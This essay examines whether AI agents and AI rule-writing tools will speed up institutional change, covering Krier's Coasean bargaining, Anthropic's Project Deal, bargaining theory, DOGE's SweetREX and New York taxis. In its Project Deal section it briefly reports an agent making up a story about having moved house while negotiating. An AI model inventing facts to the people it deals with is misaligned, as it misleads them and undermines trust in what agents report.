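In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, writing in a personal capacity, imagines that everyone has an AI agent that knows their wishes in great detail. The agents would strike deals that nobody would bother with today. If a child in your house had asthma, your agent would announce a high price for diesel trucks to enter your street, and a truck's agent would compare that price with the cost of another route. If a neighbour went into labour, everyone's agents would drop their prices to clear her way to the hospital. Taxis could pay to cut through a neighbourhood that is closed to cars. Reputation systems and automated escrow accounts, which hold the money until both sides have done their part, would enforce most of these deals. Courts would deal with the rest.

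Krier expects rules to adjust constantly under this system. Noise limits and peak electricity prices would change within seconds in response to people's bids, instead of after a council vote that takes years.

However, he doesn't want everything to change. He thinks people would agree to leave basic property rights and contract enforcement fixed, and that agents would settle on stable terms for most issues, because constant renegotiation takes a lot of resources even for AGI. Communities would decide questions about their character by a vote in which everyone counts equally. The state would still enforce contracts and ban things that no payment could make up for, such as engineered pandemics.

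Before agents can bargain, somebody also has to decide whether residents own the clean air or truckers own the right to pollute it. Krier would start with the rights in existing law and leave changes to democratic politics, which he describes as slow and ossified. He hopes agents will improve politics too. If they don't, his fast-moving fees and noise limits will rest on rights that change no faster than they do now. And if the formula for a fee stays the same, the fee may be a single, long-lasting institution even if its amount changes a thousand times a day.

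### New costs in place of the old

*The Coasean Singularity*, by five economists including Shahidi and Rusak, is more cautious. It sets superintelligence aside and covers agents that shop, apply for jobs and negotiate. The economists agree that such agents could dramatically reduce transaction costs. People usually settle negotiations early because their time is valuable, but an agent can talk to many landlords at once and start negotiating in January 2026 for a flat for the summer of 2027.

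Agents could also make better market designs practical. Deferred acceptance, for example, matches people with jobs or colleges so that no applicant and employer (or college) would both prefer each other to the matches they got. It requires everyone to rank their options, and few people want to rank thousands of jobs. An agent that has learned its owner's tastes could do the ranking. A whole market could then switch to different rules, which is closer to institutional change than making many individual sales easier.

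But easier transactions create problems too. If an application takes no effort to write, employers receive far too many, and a careful cover letter no longer shows that the applicant really wants the job. Firms may make their prices harder to compare to defeat the agents. One person can run many agents that pose as different people. A company that runs a shopping site may also refuse outside agents and offer its own, which could steer customers towards whatever the company prefers to sell.

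Some of the remedies would reintroduce costs. Shahidi and his co-authors suggest that social media users may have to pay for each post, and note that the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites charge AI agents for access. If fees, screening and identity checks added 40 to the doctor's and confectioner's costs, those costs would total 45 and the deal would fail again. Economists have been too optimistic about falling transaction costs before. Many expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers by lowering search costs, but it largely didn't. Shahidi and his co-authors treat the overall effect of agents on people's welfare as an open empirical question.

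### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic tested such agents with real goods. For *Project Deal* (2026), it recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted offers and haggled in ordinary language on the company's Slack, and couldn't consult the employees once trading had begun. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met to hand over the goods.

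Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two of the runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. The participants didn't know how the runs differed until they had filled in a survey about all four. The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

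| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The median price was $12, so the stronger model's advantage was worth about a fifth of a typical sale. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect on its results once the researchers controlled for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers set.

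People who got worse deals didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's and Haiku's deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. This is weak evidence that people didn't notice, because the sample was small. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so the survey could easily have missed a modest tendency to notice.

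### From used goods to taxes and treaties

The agents did well at a simple kind of bargaining. Each item had one clear owner, anyone who disliked an offer could ignore it and be no worse off, and the deals did not put anyone outside them at risk. The trading took place among colleagues who would see one another again, and it ended within days. Anthropic had set the rules of the market in advance, and none of the 186 deals changed a rule.

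A tax reform differs on almost every point. It binds those who voted against it, it usually has losers, and its value depends on what later governments do. A treaty has to last for years with no court above the parties. Both also require agents to know much more about what people want. Shahidi and his co-authors point out that a home seller cares mainly about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from schools to natural light. They expect the number of such considerations to be a key predictor of whether people adopt agents. Agents have also made errors that few people would accept in the negotiation of a tax code. One agent learned in ten minutes that its owner liked snowboards, then bought him one he already had. Another, while arranging for somebody to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house.

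Better models may fix such mistakes. It is harder to tell how much of the resistance to institutional change comes from the time, money and effort that bargaining takes.

### Bargains that fail even when bargaining is free

People often gain by hiding what something is worth to them. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this alone can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. Suppose a seller has an object that a buyer wants. Each privately knows what it is worth to them, the two values are independent, and either could be higher. Then no bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider subsidises them or one of them has to take part despite expecting to lose by it.

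One simple procedure shows why. The buyer and seller name prices at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If the object's value to each of them is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, then in equilibrium the seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus about 8. When the object is worth 50 to the seller and 70 to the buyer, the seller asks for 58 and the buyer offers 55, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 20 in total. They trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. No other procedure would give them more on average when values are distributed this way, yet 44% of the worthwhile trades fail. Those are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the possible gains.

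The theorem covers every procedure, however fast or cheap, so it applies to AI agents too. An agent that serves its owner well will also shade its offers. But two findings limit how much the theorem weakens the acceleration argument. McAfee (2007) showed in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* that the parties lose at most half of the possible gains to private information if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia trace the impossibility to an assumption that an extra pound is worth the same to people however rich or poor the deal leaves them. Fully efficient trade becomes possible if people are risk-averse enough, or if wealth has a strong enough effect on what they will pay.

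AI might also reveal how much people are willing to pay. A firm's agent that could infer this from a customer's past behaviour would close nearly every worthwhile sale and keep most of the gain for the firm. Customers would then have good reason to use agents that hide this information, and Shahidi and his co-authors expect some to do so.

### When everyone has to agree

Private information makes agreement much harder in large groups. In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved that, under mild conditions, when a yes-or-no decision needs everyone's consent, the chance that a group agrees to a worthwhile change falls towards zero as the group grows. Each person has a reason to exaggerate their losses from the change, and a large group has many people to satisfy.

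Suppose a developer who wants to rebuild a street needs every owner to agree, and offers so much that each has a 95% chance of accepting, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is about 60% with ten owners, 8% with fifty, and one in 28,500 with two hundred. Sending out the offers at no cost wouldn't improve these odds, and the developer may find it easier to build somewhere else.

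Krier anticipates holdouts and suggests bargaining clubs. Each owner would privately enter the lowest price they would accept, and software would combine the numbers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that owners would do best to enter their true number because all of them would receive the same price, so padding it wouldn't earn anyone more. But if every owner has to consent, the common price must be at least the highest number entered. The owner with the highest number can therefore raise the payment by padding it, and anyone who might be that owner has a reason to do so.

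His other remedy resembles a tax named after the economist Arnold Harberger. Owners would regularly pay a percentage of the value they claimed for their property. At 1% a year, someone who blocked a project by claiming that a $500,000 house was worth $10 million would owe $100,000 a year instead of $5,000. This would probably work, but an owner who planned to hold out would never volunteer for it, so some authority would have to impose the tax first.

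English villages dealt with holdouts in a similar way. Many farmed scattered strips in open fields, and one stubborn owner could obstruct a private agreement to consolidate the strips. From the eighteenth century, Parliament passed thousands of acts that allowed the owners of most of the land, typically three-quarters or four-fifths by value, to go ahead over the objections of the rest. Many poorer villagers lost the use of the common and got little in return. The acts ended the old arrangement by removing the need for everyone's consent, which easier bargaining would not have done.

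AI could still help large groups bargain when their members' private values are correlated. The impossibility results assume that these values are independent, but neighbours who breathe the same fumes probably suffer in similar ways. A procedure could therefore check each person's claim against the others', and AI agents with good data might do this well.

### Losers who would not trust the compensation

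Some changes would benefit a country as a whole but take power from the people who have to approve them. Suppose a ruling family makes 50 a year from a monopoly on imports, and abolishing the monopoly would be worth 90 a year to everyone else. The public could offer the family 60 a year to give it up, and both sides would gain. But the family would lose its power along with the monopoly, and the public could then stop paying. The family expects this and refuses. This is another commitment problem, and it would remain even if negotiating took no time or money.

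A single payment in advance would avoid the problem. But at an interest rate of 5%, 60 a year forever is worth 1,200 today, more than thirteen times what the public would gain in a year. The public might have to borrow the money, and lenders would also wonder whether they would be repaid.

Krier accepts the objection, which he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu. He replies that public records of every deal would make theft by the state more visible, and that automated audits would make corruption riskier. These measures discourage breaking a promise, and that may be enough when the temptation is small.

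*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which players reached better social outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves. This held even when one side could commit more than the other, and even when the players had to redistribute political power to make use of those commitments. If the same is true outside the laboratory, an AI enforcer that made promises binding, as in the treaties discussed earlier, could unblock reforms that unenforceable promises never would. But the ruling family would then give up its monopoly in exchange for a pension that no later government could cancel.

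### Unequal agents

Differences between agents determine who gains from a deal and may also affect whether people are willing to bargain at all. Krier expects the technology to become so cheap that a billionaire's agent will have little advantage, just as billionaires' phones are no better than anyone else's. He suggests vouchers to pay for poorer people's agents in the meantime. Shahidi and his co-authors are less sure. Copies of software cost almost nothing, which should keep prices low, but if an agent performs better with more computing power, people may spend more on computing as the stakes rise. They expect the benefit of extra computing to taper off eventually, though.

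Readers who commented on Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute blog raised a further worry. One pointed out that someone with a more powerful agent might cheat the payment system and then bribe whoever came to enforce the rules. AI agents could differ in ability much more than people do, which would make the problem worse than it is today.

A weaker party that understands the risk may be safest leaving existing agreements alone. A trade union whose employer had a much better agent would have good reason to keep an old contract, even a flawed one, because its members know what it means. If weaker parties don't notice their disadvantage, as may have happened in Project Deal, they will keep agreeing to changes, and institutions will change faster, mostly in the other side's favour. Once they notice, they may demand rules that forbid renegotiation.

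### Promises that are too easy to reopen

Lower bargaining costs can also reduce the value of an agreement before anyone signs it. Suppose a bank lends money to a bakery on condition that the bakery closes if it misses a sales target. The bakery is worth 30 to the bank if it closes, and 70 to the bank and the baker together if it stays open. If the baker misses the target, they would therefore gain 40 by agreeing to keep it open. If bargaining costs 50, they won't make that agreement, so the threat of closure is real and the baker works hard to avoid it. If bargaining costs 5, they have 35 to share and will make a new deal. The baker knows this from the start and has less reason to work hard. The bank knows it too, so it charges more for the loan or refuses to lend.

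These are the same numbers as in the dispute over the mortar, where cutting the cost from 50 to 5 made both men better off, but here the cut may prevent the loan. *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1990) reviewed a body of theory with the same implication. The parties renegotiate only when both gain from it at the time, but expecting to renegotiate can make the original contract worth considerably less to them. The paper also notes that courts don't usually interfere when both sides agree to replace a contract. A clause that forbids renegotiation is therefore little help, because the parties can agree to drop it.

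Today, the trouble and expense of renegotiating help make some threats and promises believable. If AI removes that trouble and expense, people who relied on them will want a substitute. They could have software hold the money and pay it out on fixed conditions, whatever the parties say later, or instruct an AI enforcer to ignore any new agreement between them. The bank and the baker might both want this when they sign. Neighbours arguing about a mortar probably wouldn't, because one of them may move away or buy a quieter machine. So AI could make some agreements much easier to change and lead people to make others unchangeable.

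The case for fixed terms is even stronger where one side could reopen an arrangement without the other's consent. Suppose a farmer can spend 60 on drainage that will add 100 to the value of her crops. If she expects the authorities to revise her land rights later and give half of the gain to somebody else, she won't invest, because she would keep only 50. Krier agrees that "constant renegotiation of property rights would destroy investment incentives". He would therefore allow some rules to ossify by mutual agreement, and he suggests that agents could put an explicit price on stability. Investors with a lot to lose would presumably pay the most for it, so the rules that protect large investments may be among the last to change.

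Cheaper drafting may add to the rigidity. Coase argued that firms exist partly because it is costly to make a separate contract for everything, so managers direct staff instead. A lawyer might write a lease that covers twenty possible events, while an AI agent could cover twenty thousand at little extra cost. If software applied the terms literally, an unforeseen event could leave both sides stuck with an absurd result. But the parties would need to renegotiate less often, because the contract would already cover most of what happened. Constitutions that are easy to amend have tended to last longer, and the same might be true of contracts that adjust themselves. Such a lease could run for ninety-nine years without being renegotiated, even if the rent and noise limit changed every week.

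## Governments that use AI to write and repeal rules

AI agents that bargain for people can change only what those people have the right to change. Laws and regulations bind everybody, so changing them requires a government. The United Arab Emirates and the United States have both announced that AI will help them change these rules much faster. Their plans are an early test of the argument that AI will speed up institutional change.

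### Three programmes

In April 2025 the UAE announced a system that uses AI to help write new laws and revise old ones. The Dubai Media Office promised that it would speed up the legislative process, from research to enactment, by up to 70%. Under the plan, as the law firm Akin Gump described it in *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), officials would build a database of laws, court judgments and government services to track how each law affects society, and AI would suggest changes. The cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run the system, and its secretariat presented the plan to more than 120 officials in May, according to UAE Legislation's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025).

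The 70% was a forecast, and it is unclear how many laws the system had helped to enact by late 2026. The figure is also ambiguous. A law that used to take 24 months would take about 7 if the time fell by 70%, but about 14 if the speed rose by 70%.

Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* describes a leaked July 2025 presentation from the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk first led. The presentation listed 100,000 of more than 200,000 federal regulations as ones that "can be deleted". DOGE wanted agencies to finish their own lists by 1 September and wanted half of all regulations gone by January 2026. According to *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, by the lawyers Ascher and Lewis, DOGE expected to save 93% of the working hours and allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each proposal.

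DOGE pitched a version of the tool, called SweetREX, to the housing department, HUD. According to documents described in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, the tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, and staff would make the final decision. But the instructions made deletion the "default case", and anyone who disagreed had to explain why in a spreadsheet. The presentation estimated that people needed about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 public comments, or about 1.3 seconds per comment, and that the tool would cut the total to 2.4 hours. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the work often took weeks, even on rules the department was trying to rush.

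The mass repeal didn't happen. In *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026), George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center examined the 646 deregulatory actions that the administration claimed in its first report card. Only 218 of them changed the Code of Federal Regulations, where binding rules are printed, and most of those removed text that was already obsolete. For example, the Department of Agriculture took credit for cutting rules for tobacco programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years before. The 218 actions equal about 0.2% of DOGE's 100,000, but the comparison is rough because one action can delete many sections of the code, and HUD's guide for reviewers, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), lists every section separately. In July 2026 the administration published a new plan to cut 702 rules, according to *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*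 (Revell, 2026). It isn't clear that the AI tool contributed to any repeal. One of FedScoop's sources could not tell, from the documents or the government's official journal, whether HUD had rescinded any rule based on the tool's output.

The Department of Transportation wants to use Google's Gemini model to write rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with Gemini producing the first draft in 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. At a demonstration the month before, the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The sample it produced looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. By January the department had used AI to draft one aviation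 rule but had not published it. It is unclear whether that rule has since taken effect.

CEI's *Mid-year 2026* (2026) counted 1,454 final rules by 30 June, which puts the year on course for fewer than 3,000. Annual totals have been that low only twice before, both times under Trump. An agency normally has to issue a new rule to remove an old one, so the number of final rules should have risen if AI had sped up rulemaking or repeal across the government. The total is low partly because the administration wanted fewer new rules, but it is still hard to reconcile with the successful repeal of many old ones.

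No court appears to have ruled on either of the American rule-writing tools, but one has ruled on a related use of AI. In early 2025 two DOGE employees gave ChatGPT descriptions of humanities grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. ChatGPT flagged a whaling museum that hoped to create an "inclusive" experience. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that DOGE adopted the answers wholesale. In May 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that canceling more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection. Government lawyers had argued that ChatGPT's answers merely provided context, but she replied that they counted as the government's own because DOGE had chosen the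 tool and written the question.

### Why faster drafting need not mean faster law

If a rule takes 24 months from first idea to legal force, and drafting takes 4 of those months, using AI to make drafting instant would cut the total only to 20 months, making the process 1.2 times as fast. Speeding up one stage can never save more time than that stage took, a limit programmers know as Amdahl's law.

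Much of the remaining time goes on consultation. An American agency has to publish its proposal, invite comments and respond to the significant ones, which usually takes at least a year, according to Government Executive's *Experts say Trump inflated his deregulation numbers* (2026). Suppose consultation in the example takes 10 months, with 2 for the public to comment and 8 for officials to read the comments and reply. The table compares some ways to save time.

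| Change to the process | Total time | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 1 |
| Instant drafting | 20 months | 1.2 times |
| Instant drafting, and AI cuts the reading and replying to 2 months | 14 months | 1.7 times |
| No AI, but no consultation either | 14 months | 1.7 times |
| Instant drafting and no consultation | 10 months | 2.4 times |

With these invented numbers, a government gains as much by skipping consultation as by automating both the drafting and the replies. The Trump administration has tried to skip it by telling agencies to rely on a "good cause" exception when they repeal rules they consider unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. An analyst at Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes many of the repeals, told Government Executive that agencies used to invoke the exception rarely and now do so quite often.

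American courts can then undo these time savings by striking down rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency that simply approves an AI's output would be easy to challenge, because it would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model, how it checked the results, and why it trusted them. They accept that agencies may never automate so completely, and DOGE's former general counsel has said human lawyers and policy experts would still have substantial work to do.

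Suppose courts strike down 10% of carefully written rules, and the agency has to start again each time. The 24-month rule would then take 26.7 months on average, not counting time in court. If instant drafting cut the process to 20 months but raised the share struck down to 25%, the average would still be 26.7 months.

The danger exists even without AI. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) had counted 68 cases by November 2025 in which courts found the administration's conduct arbitrary and capricious, though these covered much more than rulemaking. Federal judges in two cities also found that a rule narrowing student loan forgiveness exceeded the Education Department's powers and struck it down, according to Law360's *Trump Public Loan Forgiveness Rule Is Unlawful, Judges Find*. Better drafting might save a rule with weak reasoning,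 but not one that exceeds a department's legal powers.

### Veto players

Some changes need a new statute. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) reports a finding by the news site The Lever that officials planned to use SweetREX to write those statutes too. Congress would still have to pass them.

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for people or bodies that must agree to a change before it can happen. In the United States, a new law normally needs the House, the Senate and the president, or large enough majorities to override the president. In a hypothetical case, a tax stands at 20%. The House wants 30%, the Senate 24% and the president 10%, and each prefers the rate closest to its ideal. The House and Senate will reject any cut and the president will veto any rise, so the tax stays at 20% however many bills an AI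 drafts. If voters then elect a president who wants 26%, all three prefer any rate between 20% and 28% to the current 20%. The election makes the change possible, and faster drafting by AI might then save a few weeks.

AI could help veto players find deals that cover several issues, much as private agents might. For example, the president could accept a higher tax in return for a weaker environmental rule. Such a deal would still face the commitment problem if the two votes came at different times.

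Veto players protect whatever happens if nobody acts, which is not always the old rule. At the end of Trump's first term, the health department issued a "sunset rule" under which its regulations would expire after five to ten years unless officials reviewed them. The Biden administration withdrew it before it took effect. Under such a rule, anyone able to block or delay the reviews could cause regulations to expire. DOGE similarly made deletion the default at HUD, but only on an internal spreadsheet. Legally, a rule still stayed in force until the department completed the steps to remove it.

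Businesses don't always push for repeal. The GW Regulatory Studies Center cites the economist George Stigler's observation that the cost of complying with a rule can keep new competitors out, so established firms may quietly defend rules they complain about in public. The Center thinks sweeping repeal campaigns tend to clear out dead rules and leave the most entrenched ones alone. An AI tool that ranks rules by how easy they are to delete could make this worse by putting the rules nobody defends first.

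Repeal can be quick without any AI when everyone who could block it agrees. The Congressional Review Act lets both houses of Congress cancel a recent rule by simple majority, if the president signs, so a rule that took two years to write can be repealed in a few weeks. Republicans used the Act to cancel 16 late Obama rules in Trump's first term and 22 Biden rules in his second, and Democrats cancelled three Trump rules in between. By early 2026 Congress had also voted to revoke a 2023 order meant to protect about 225,500 acres in Minnesota from mining for twenty years. After a repeal, the agency may not issue a substantially similar rule unless Congress passes a new law allowing it, and that ban may last for decades.

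### When the other side has AI too

AI can also write comments, complaints and lawsuits, which somebody has to read. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, the economist Samuel Hammond discussed "distributed denial of service" attacks on courts and regulators. The term comes from computer security, where attackers flood a website with so many requests that it stops working.

In a simple queue, a small increase in filings can cause a long delay. Consider an office that can decide 10 appeals a month and receives 9. If appeals arrive at random and vary randomly in difficulty, the average time from filing to decision is 1/(10 − 9), or one month. With 10% more appeals, it rises to 1/(10 − 9.9), or ten months. While the office receives more than 10 a month, the backlog keeps growing. But if AI also lets the office decide 11 a month, the average time with 9.9 filings falls to just under a month.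 Delays therefore depend on whether officials can use AI as readily as the people who file appeals.

Agencies may not be able to adopt AI as quickly as the people who challenge their decisions. Anyone can have a chatbot write an appeal the day they hear of a decision, while an agency has to be ready to defend its methods in court. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) notes that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses AI to judge whether each comment supports or opposes a proposal, and that the Transportation Department uses it to sort comments. Former officials warn that courts may overturn the results, since it is generally impossible to trace how such systems reach their conclusions.

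The number of public comments may be a smaller problem for agencies than their variety. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that a single college student had submitted under invented names. The commission still voted for repeal seven months after publishing the proposal. Agencies don't count comments as votes, and they can use software to group identical ones. Answering two hundred different, well-researched objections would take far longer than answering a million copies of one, and AI makes both easy to produce.

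Public comments written by AI will be hard to tell from those written by people. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used an early language model to submit 1,001 comments on a health insurance plan in Idaho. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received on the plan. People who tried to separate them from human comments did no better than chance.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on quotations or precedents that AI had made up. It had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. These cases show that people were already using AI to write court filings, and that judges and opposing lawyers were spending time checking them. The database is a poor measure of AI's effect on delay, because it leaves out competent AI-written filings and mistakes that nobody noticed.

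Congestion would slow repeals as well as new rules, so it mostly favours whatever is already in force. It can also help a government that acts first and waits for someone to sue. DOGE cancelled the humanities grants in April 2025, and the ruling against it came thirteen months later. A slower court would have left the grantees without their money for longer. People who can afford to may avoid public courts by writing private arbitration into their contracts. This would fit Hammond's view that lower transaction costs could push people towards private alternatives to government.

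### Changing the rules and changing who rules

El Salvador shows how fast a constitution can change when one party controls every veto. Amendments used to need the approval of two successive legislatures, which gave voters a chance to intervene. In January 2025 President Nayib Bukele's party, which held 54 of the 60 seats, completed a change that let a single legislature amend the constitution. In one day, 31 July, the assembly abolished limits on presidential re-election and lengthened the president's term from five years to six. AI could have saved the drafters a few hours at most. The purpose of these rapid changes was to let Bukele stay in power.

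The two kinds of change can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose that a ruler faces one new threat each year, such as a popular rival or a messaging app that the police cannot read, and that each threat has a 20% chance of ending the ruler's time in office unless a new law counters it. If lawmaking is slow and the ruler counters only a quarter of the threats, the risk of losing power is 15% a year and the median time in office is about four years. If lawmaking is fast enough to counter three-quarters of them, the risk falls to 5% a year and the median rises to more than thirteen years. The ruler changes the law three times as often and stays in office about three times as long, so a count of new laws alone would seem to support the acceleration argument.

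Tsebelis expected governments, and sometimes whole regimes, to be more likely to fall where veto players blocked every response to a crisis. By the same logic, a regime that can adapt its laws quickly should be harder to bring down. But it might also pass bad laws that veto players would have stopped.

The UAE fits the pattern fairly well. Important decisions need the agreement of five of the seven emirates' rulers, including those of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. The Federal National Council, which resembles a parliament, can only advise. The country has rewritten a good deal of its social law in recent years, including a 2020 reform that decriminalized cohabitation by unmarried couples. The families that rule Abu Dhabi and Dubai have done so since before the country existed. A 70% gain in lawmaking speed is more plausible there than in Washington because fewer people can block a law. For the same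 reason, faster lawmaking is unlikely to threaten the rulers.

In a country with real elections, making rules easier to change also helps whoever wins next. Both American parties have used the Congressional Review Act to overturn agency rules, and every new administration reverses much of its predecessor's guidance. AI could make these reversals faster and more extensive without changing the constitution. This holds only as long as the winners of an election cannot rewrite election law just as quickly.

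The American administration has also tried to reduce the number of people who can stop it. It requires independent regulators to send proposed rules to the White House, and it has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether federal judges may cancel a rule for the whole country, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*. If the Court sides with the administration, an unlawful rule might survive wherever nobody has successfully sued, which could speed up policy far more than having AI draft rules in 20 minutes.

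AI may have its largest effect inside ministries. Civil servants have no formal veto, but a minister who needs experts to write a rule has to persuade them or wait while they raise problems. The Transportation Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. If Gemini can do most of what they did, the department can write rules without their labour or consent. ProPublica learned of the Gemini plan partly from six of the department's employees, some of whom described it because it alarmed them.

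## Taxi licences and a software licence

People who lack the authority to repeal a rule can sometimes bypass it with an alternative that the rule doesn't cover. Ride-hailing companies bypassed city taxi licences this way in the 2010s, and in March 2026 a programmer used AI to bypass a software licence.

### Hammond's theory of the state

Samuel Hammond, who warned of AI-written filings overwhelming courts and regulators, treats the taxi case as a small model of what AI will do to governments. His *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays republished by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), applies Coase's theory of the firm to the state. Hammond thinks governments, like firms, take on tasks when arranging them by contract would be more trouble. People who breathe dirty air could negotiate with every polluter, but taxing pollution is far easier. If technology makes such contracts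 easier or harder to arrange, the state's best size changes too.

AI could strengthen or weaken the state relative to the rest of society. Hammond cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the spread of railways and telegraphs across the United States between 1817 and 1905 and found that the federal bureaucracy grew once politicians could monitor distant officials. AI makes monitoring easier still, which alone would suggest a larger state. But Hammond expects liberal governments to weaken relative to the rest of society, because private firms adopt AI faster and constitutional rights restrain them less. If a near-perfect lie detector existed, for example, a suspect could refuse to be tested by the police, but an employer could secretly use it on a recording of a worker's face.

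Hammond's example of this is ride-hailing. Apps made it easy for riders and drivers to find each other, and customer ratings replaced some of the functions of licensing. In New York, Hammond writes, taxis went from about 90% of trips to about 10% "in just five years", and control passed from a public commission to competing private platforms. He then imagines AI causing similar shifts elsewhere if the American government barely adapts. In this scenario, by the mid-2030s private arbitrators handle more and more lawsuits, and consumers trust AI underwriters more than government inspectors. Later, families leave public schools, and after 2040 many cities become company towns. Hammond calls this informed speculation, so it matters whether his account of the taxi industry is accurate.

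### What happened to New York's taxis

New York has limited the number of its taxis since 1937 with medallions, metal plates that allow a cab to pick up people who hail it in the street. A medallion originally cost $10. For decades there were fewer than 14,000, and by 2014 they were selling for more than $1 million each.

Uber arrived in 2011 and registered as a car service instead of buying medallions. Car services could carry only passengers who had booked ahead, but a booking made by phone two minutes ahead was enough. Lenders who had financed medallions sued the city, but in 2015 a judge in Queens ruled against them, writing that owners could not reasonably have expected a medallion to protect them from new technology. By 2018 many medallions were selling for less than $200,000.

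The price of a medallion depends partly on how long buyers expect the licensing system to last. Suppose a medallion brings in $50,000 a year more than its owner could earn without one, and investors want a return of 5%. If they expect the extra income to last forever, they will pay 50,000/0.05, or $1 million. If they think the system has a breakdown rate h, they will pay only 50,000/(0.05 + h). An h of 3.65%, the historical figure for constitutions, gives $578,000, and an h of 20% gives $200,000. Buyers were still paying the top price three years after Uber arrived, so even with a lot of money at stake, they badly overestimated how long the system would last.

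Uber probably wasn't the only cause of the crash. In 2019 The New York Times reported that reckless lending had driven prices up from about $200,000 in 2002, while drivers' incomes hardly rose. Some of that increase would have disappeared anyway. Many of the people who lost money were immigrant drivers who had borrowed to buy their own cab. In 2021, after a hunger strike, the city agreed to guarantee loans reduced to $170,000 each.

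Hammond's trip figures are roughly right about the direction of change but overstate its speed. In September 2014, yellow taxis still made more than 90% of combined yellow taxi and Uber trips. For later years, the table uses the city's trip records.

| Month | Yellow taxi trips | Trips by the large apps | Taxis' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 7.0 million | 20.2 million | 26% |
| January 2021 | 1.4 million | 11.9 million | 10% |
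| January 2024 | 3.0 million | 19.7 million | 13% |

Taxis' share fell to 10% only during the pandemic. These shares also leave out the older car services, which had carried passengers in the outer boroughs for decades because yellow cabs rarely went there. So New Yorkers were already bypassing the medallion in a small way before smartphones.

Falling transaction costs made the apps useful, but the apps also had help from investors, who paid for part of each ride for years. Uber made no annual operating profit until 2023. The company also lobbied hard. It left Austin in 2016 after voters insisted on fingerprint checks for drivers, and returned the next year when the Texas legislature overruled the city.

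### New incumbents and new rules

The change has lasted in that nobody expects the medallion to recover its old position, but the period when almost anyone could start driving was short. In 2018, seven years after Uber arrived, New York capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles. It then set minimum pay for their drivers, at first about $17 an hour after expenses. Like the 1937 limit, the cap favoured those already in the business.

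Other governments went further. London refused to renew Uber's licence in 2017 and 2019, and courts restored it after the company changed how it operated. Uber left Denmark in 2017 when a new law required fare meters and seat sensors. It returned in 2025 by working with a licensed taxi company.

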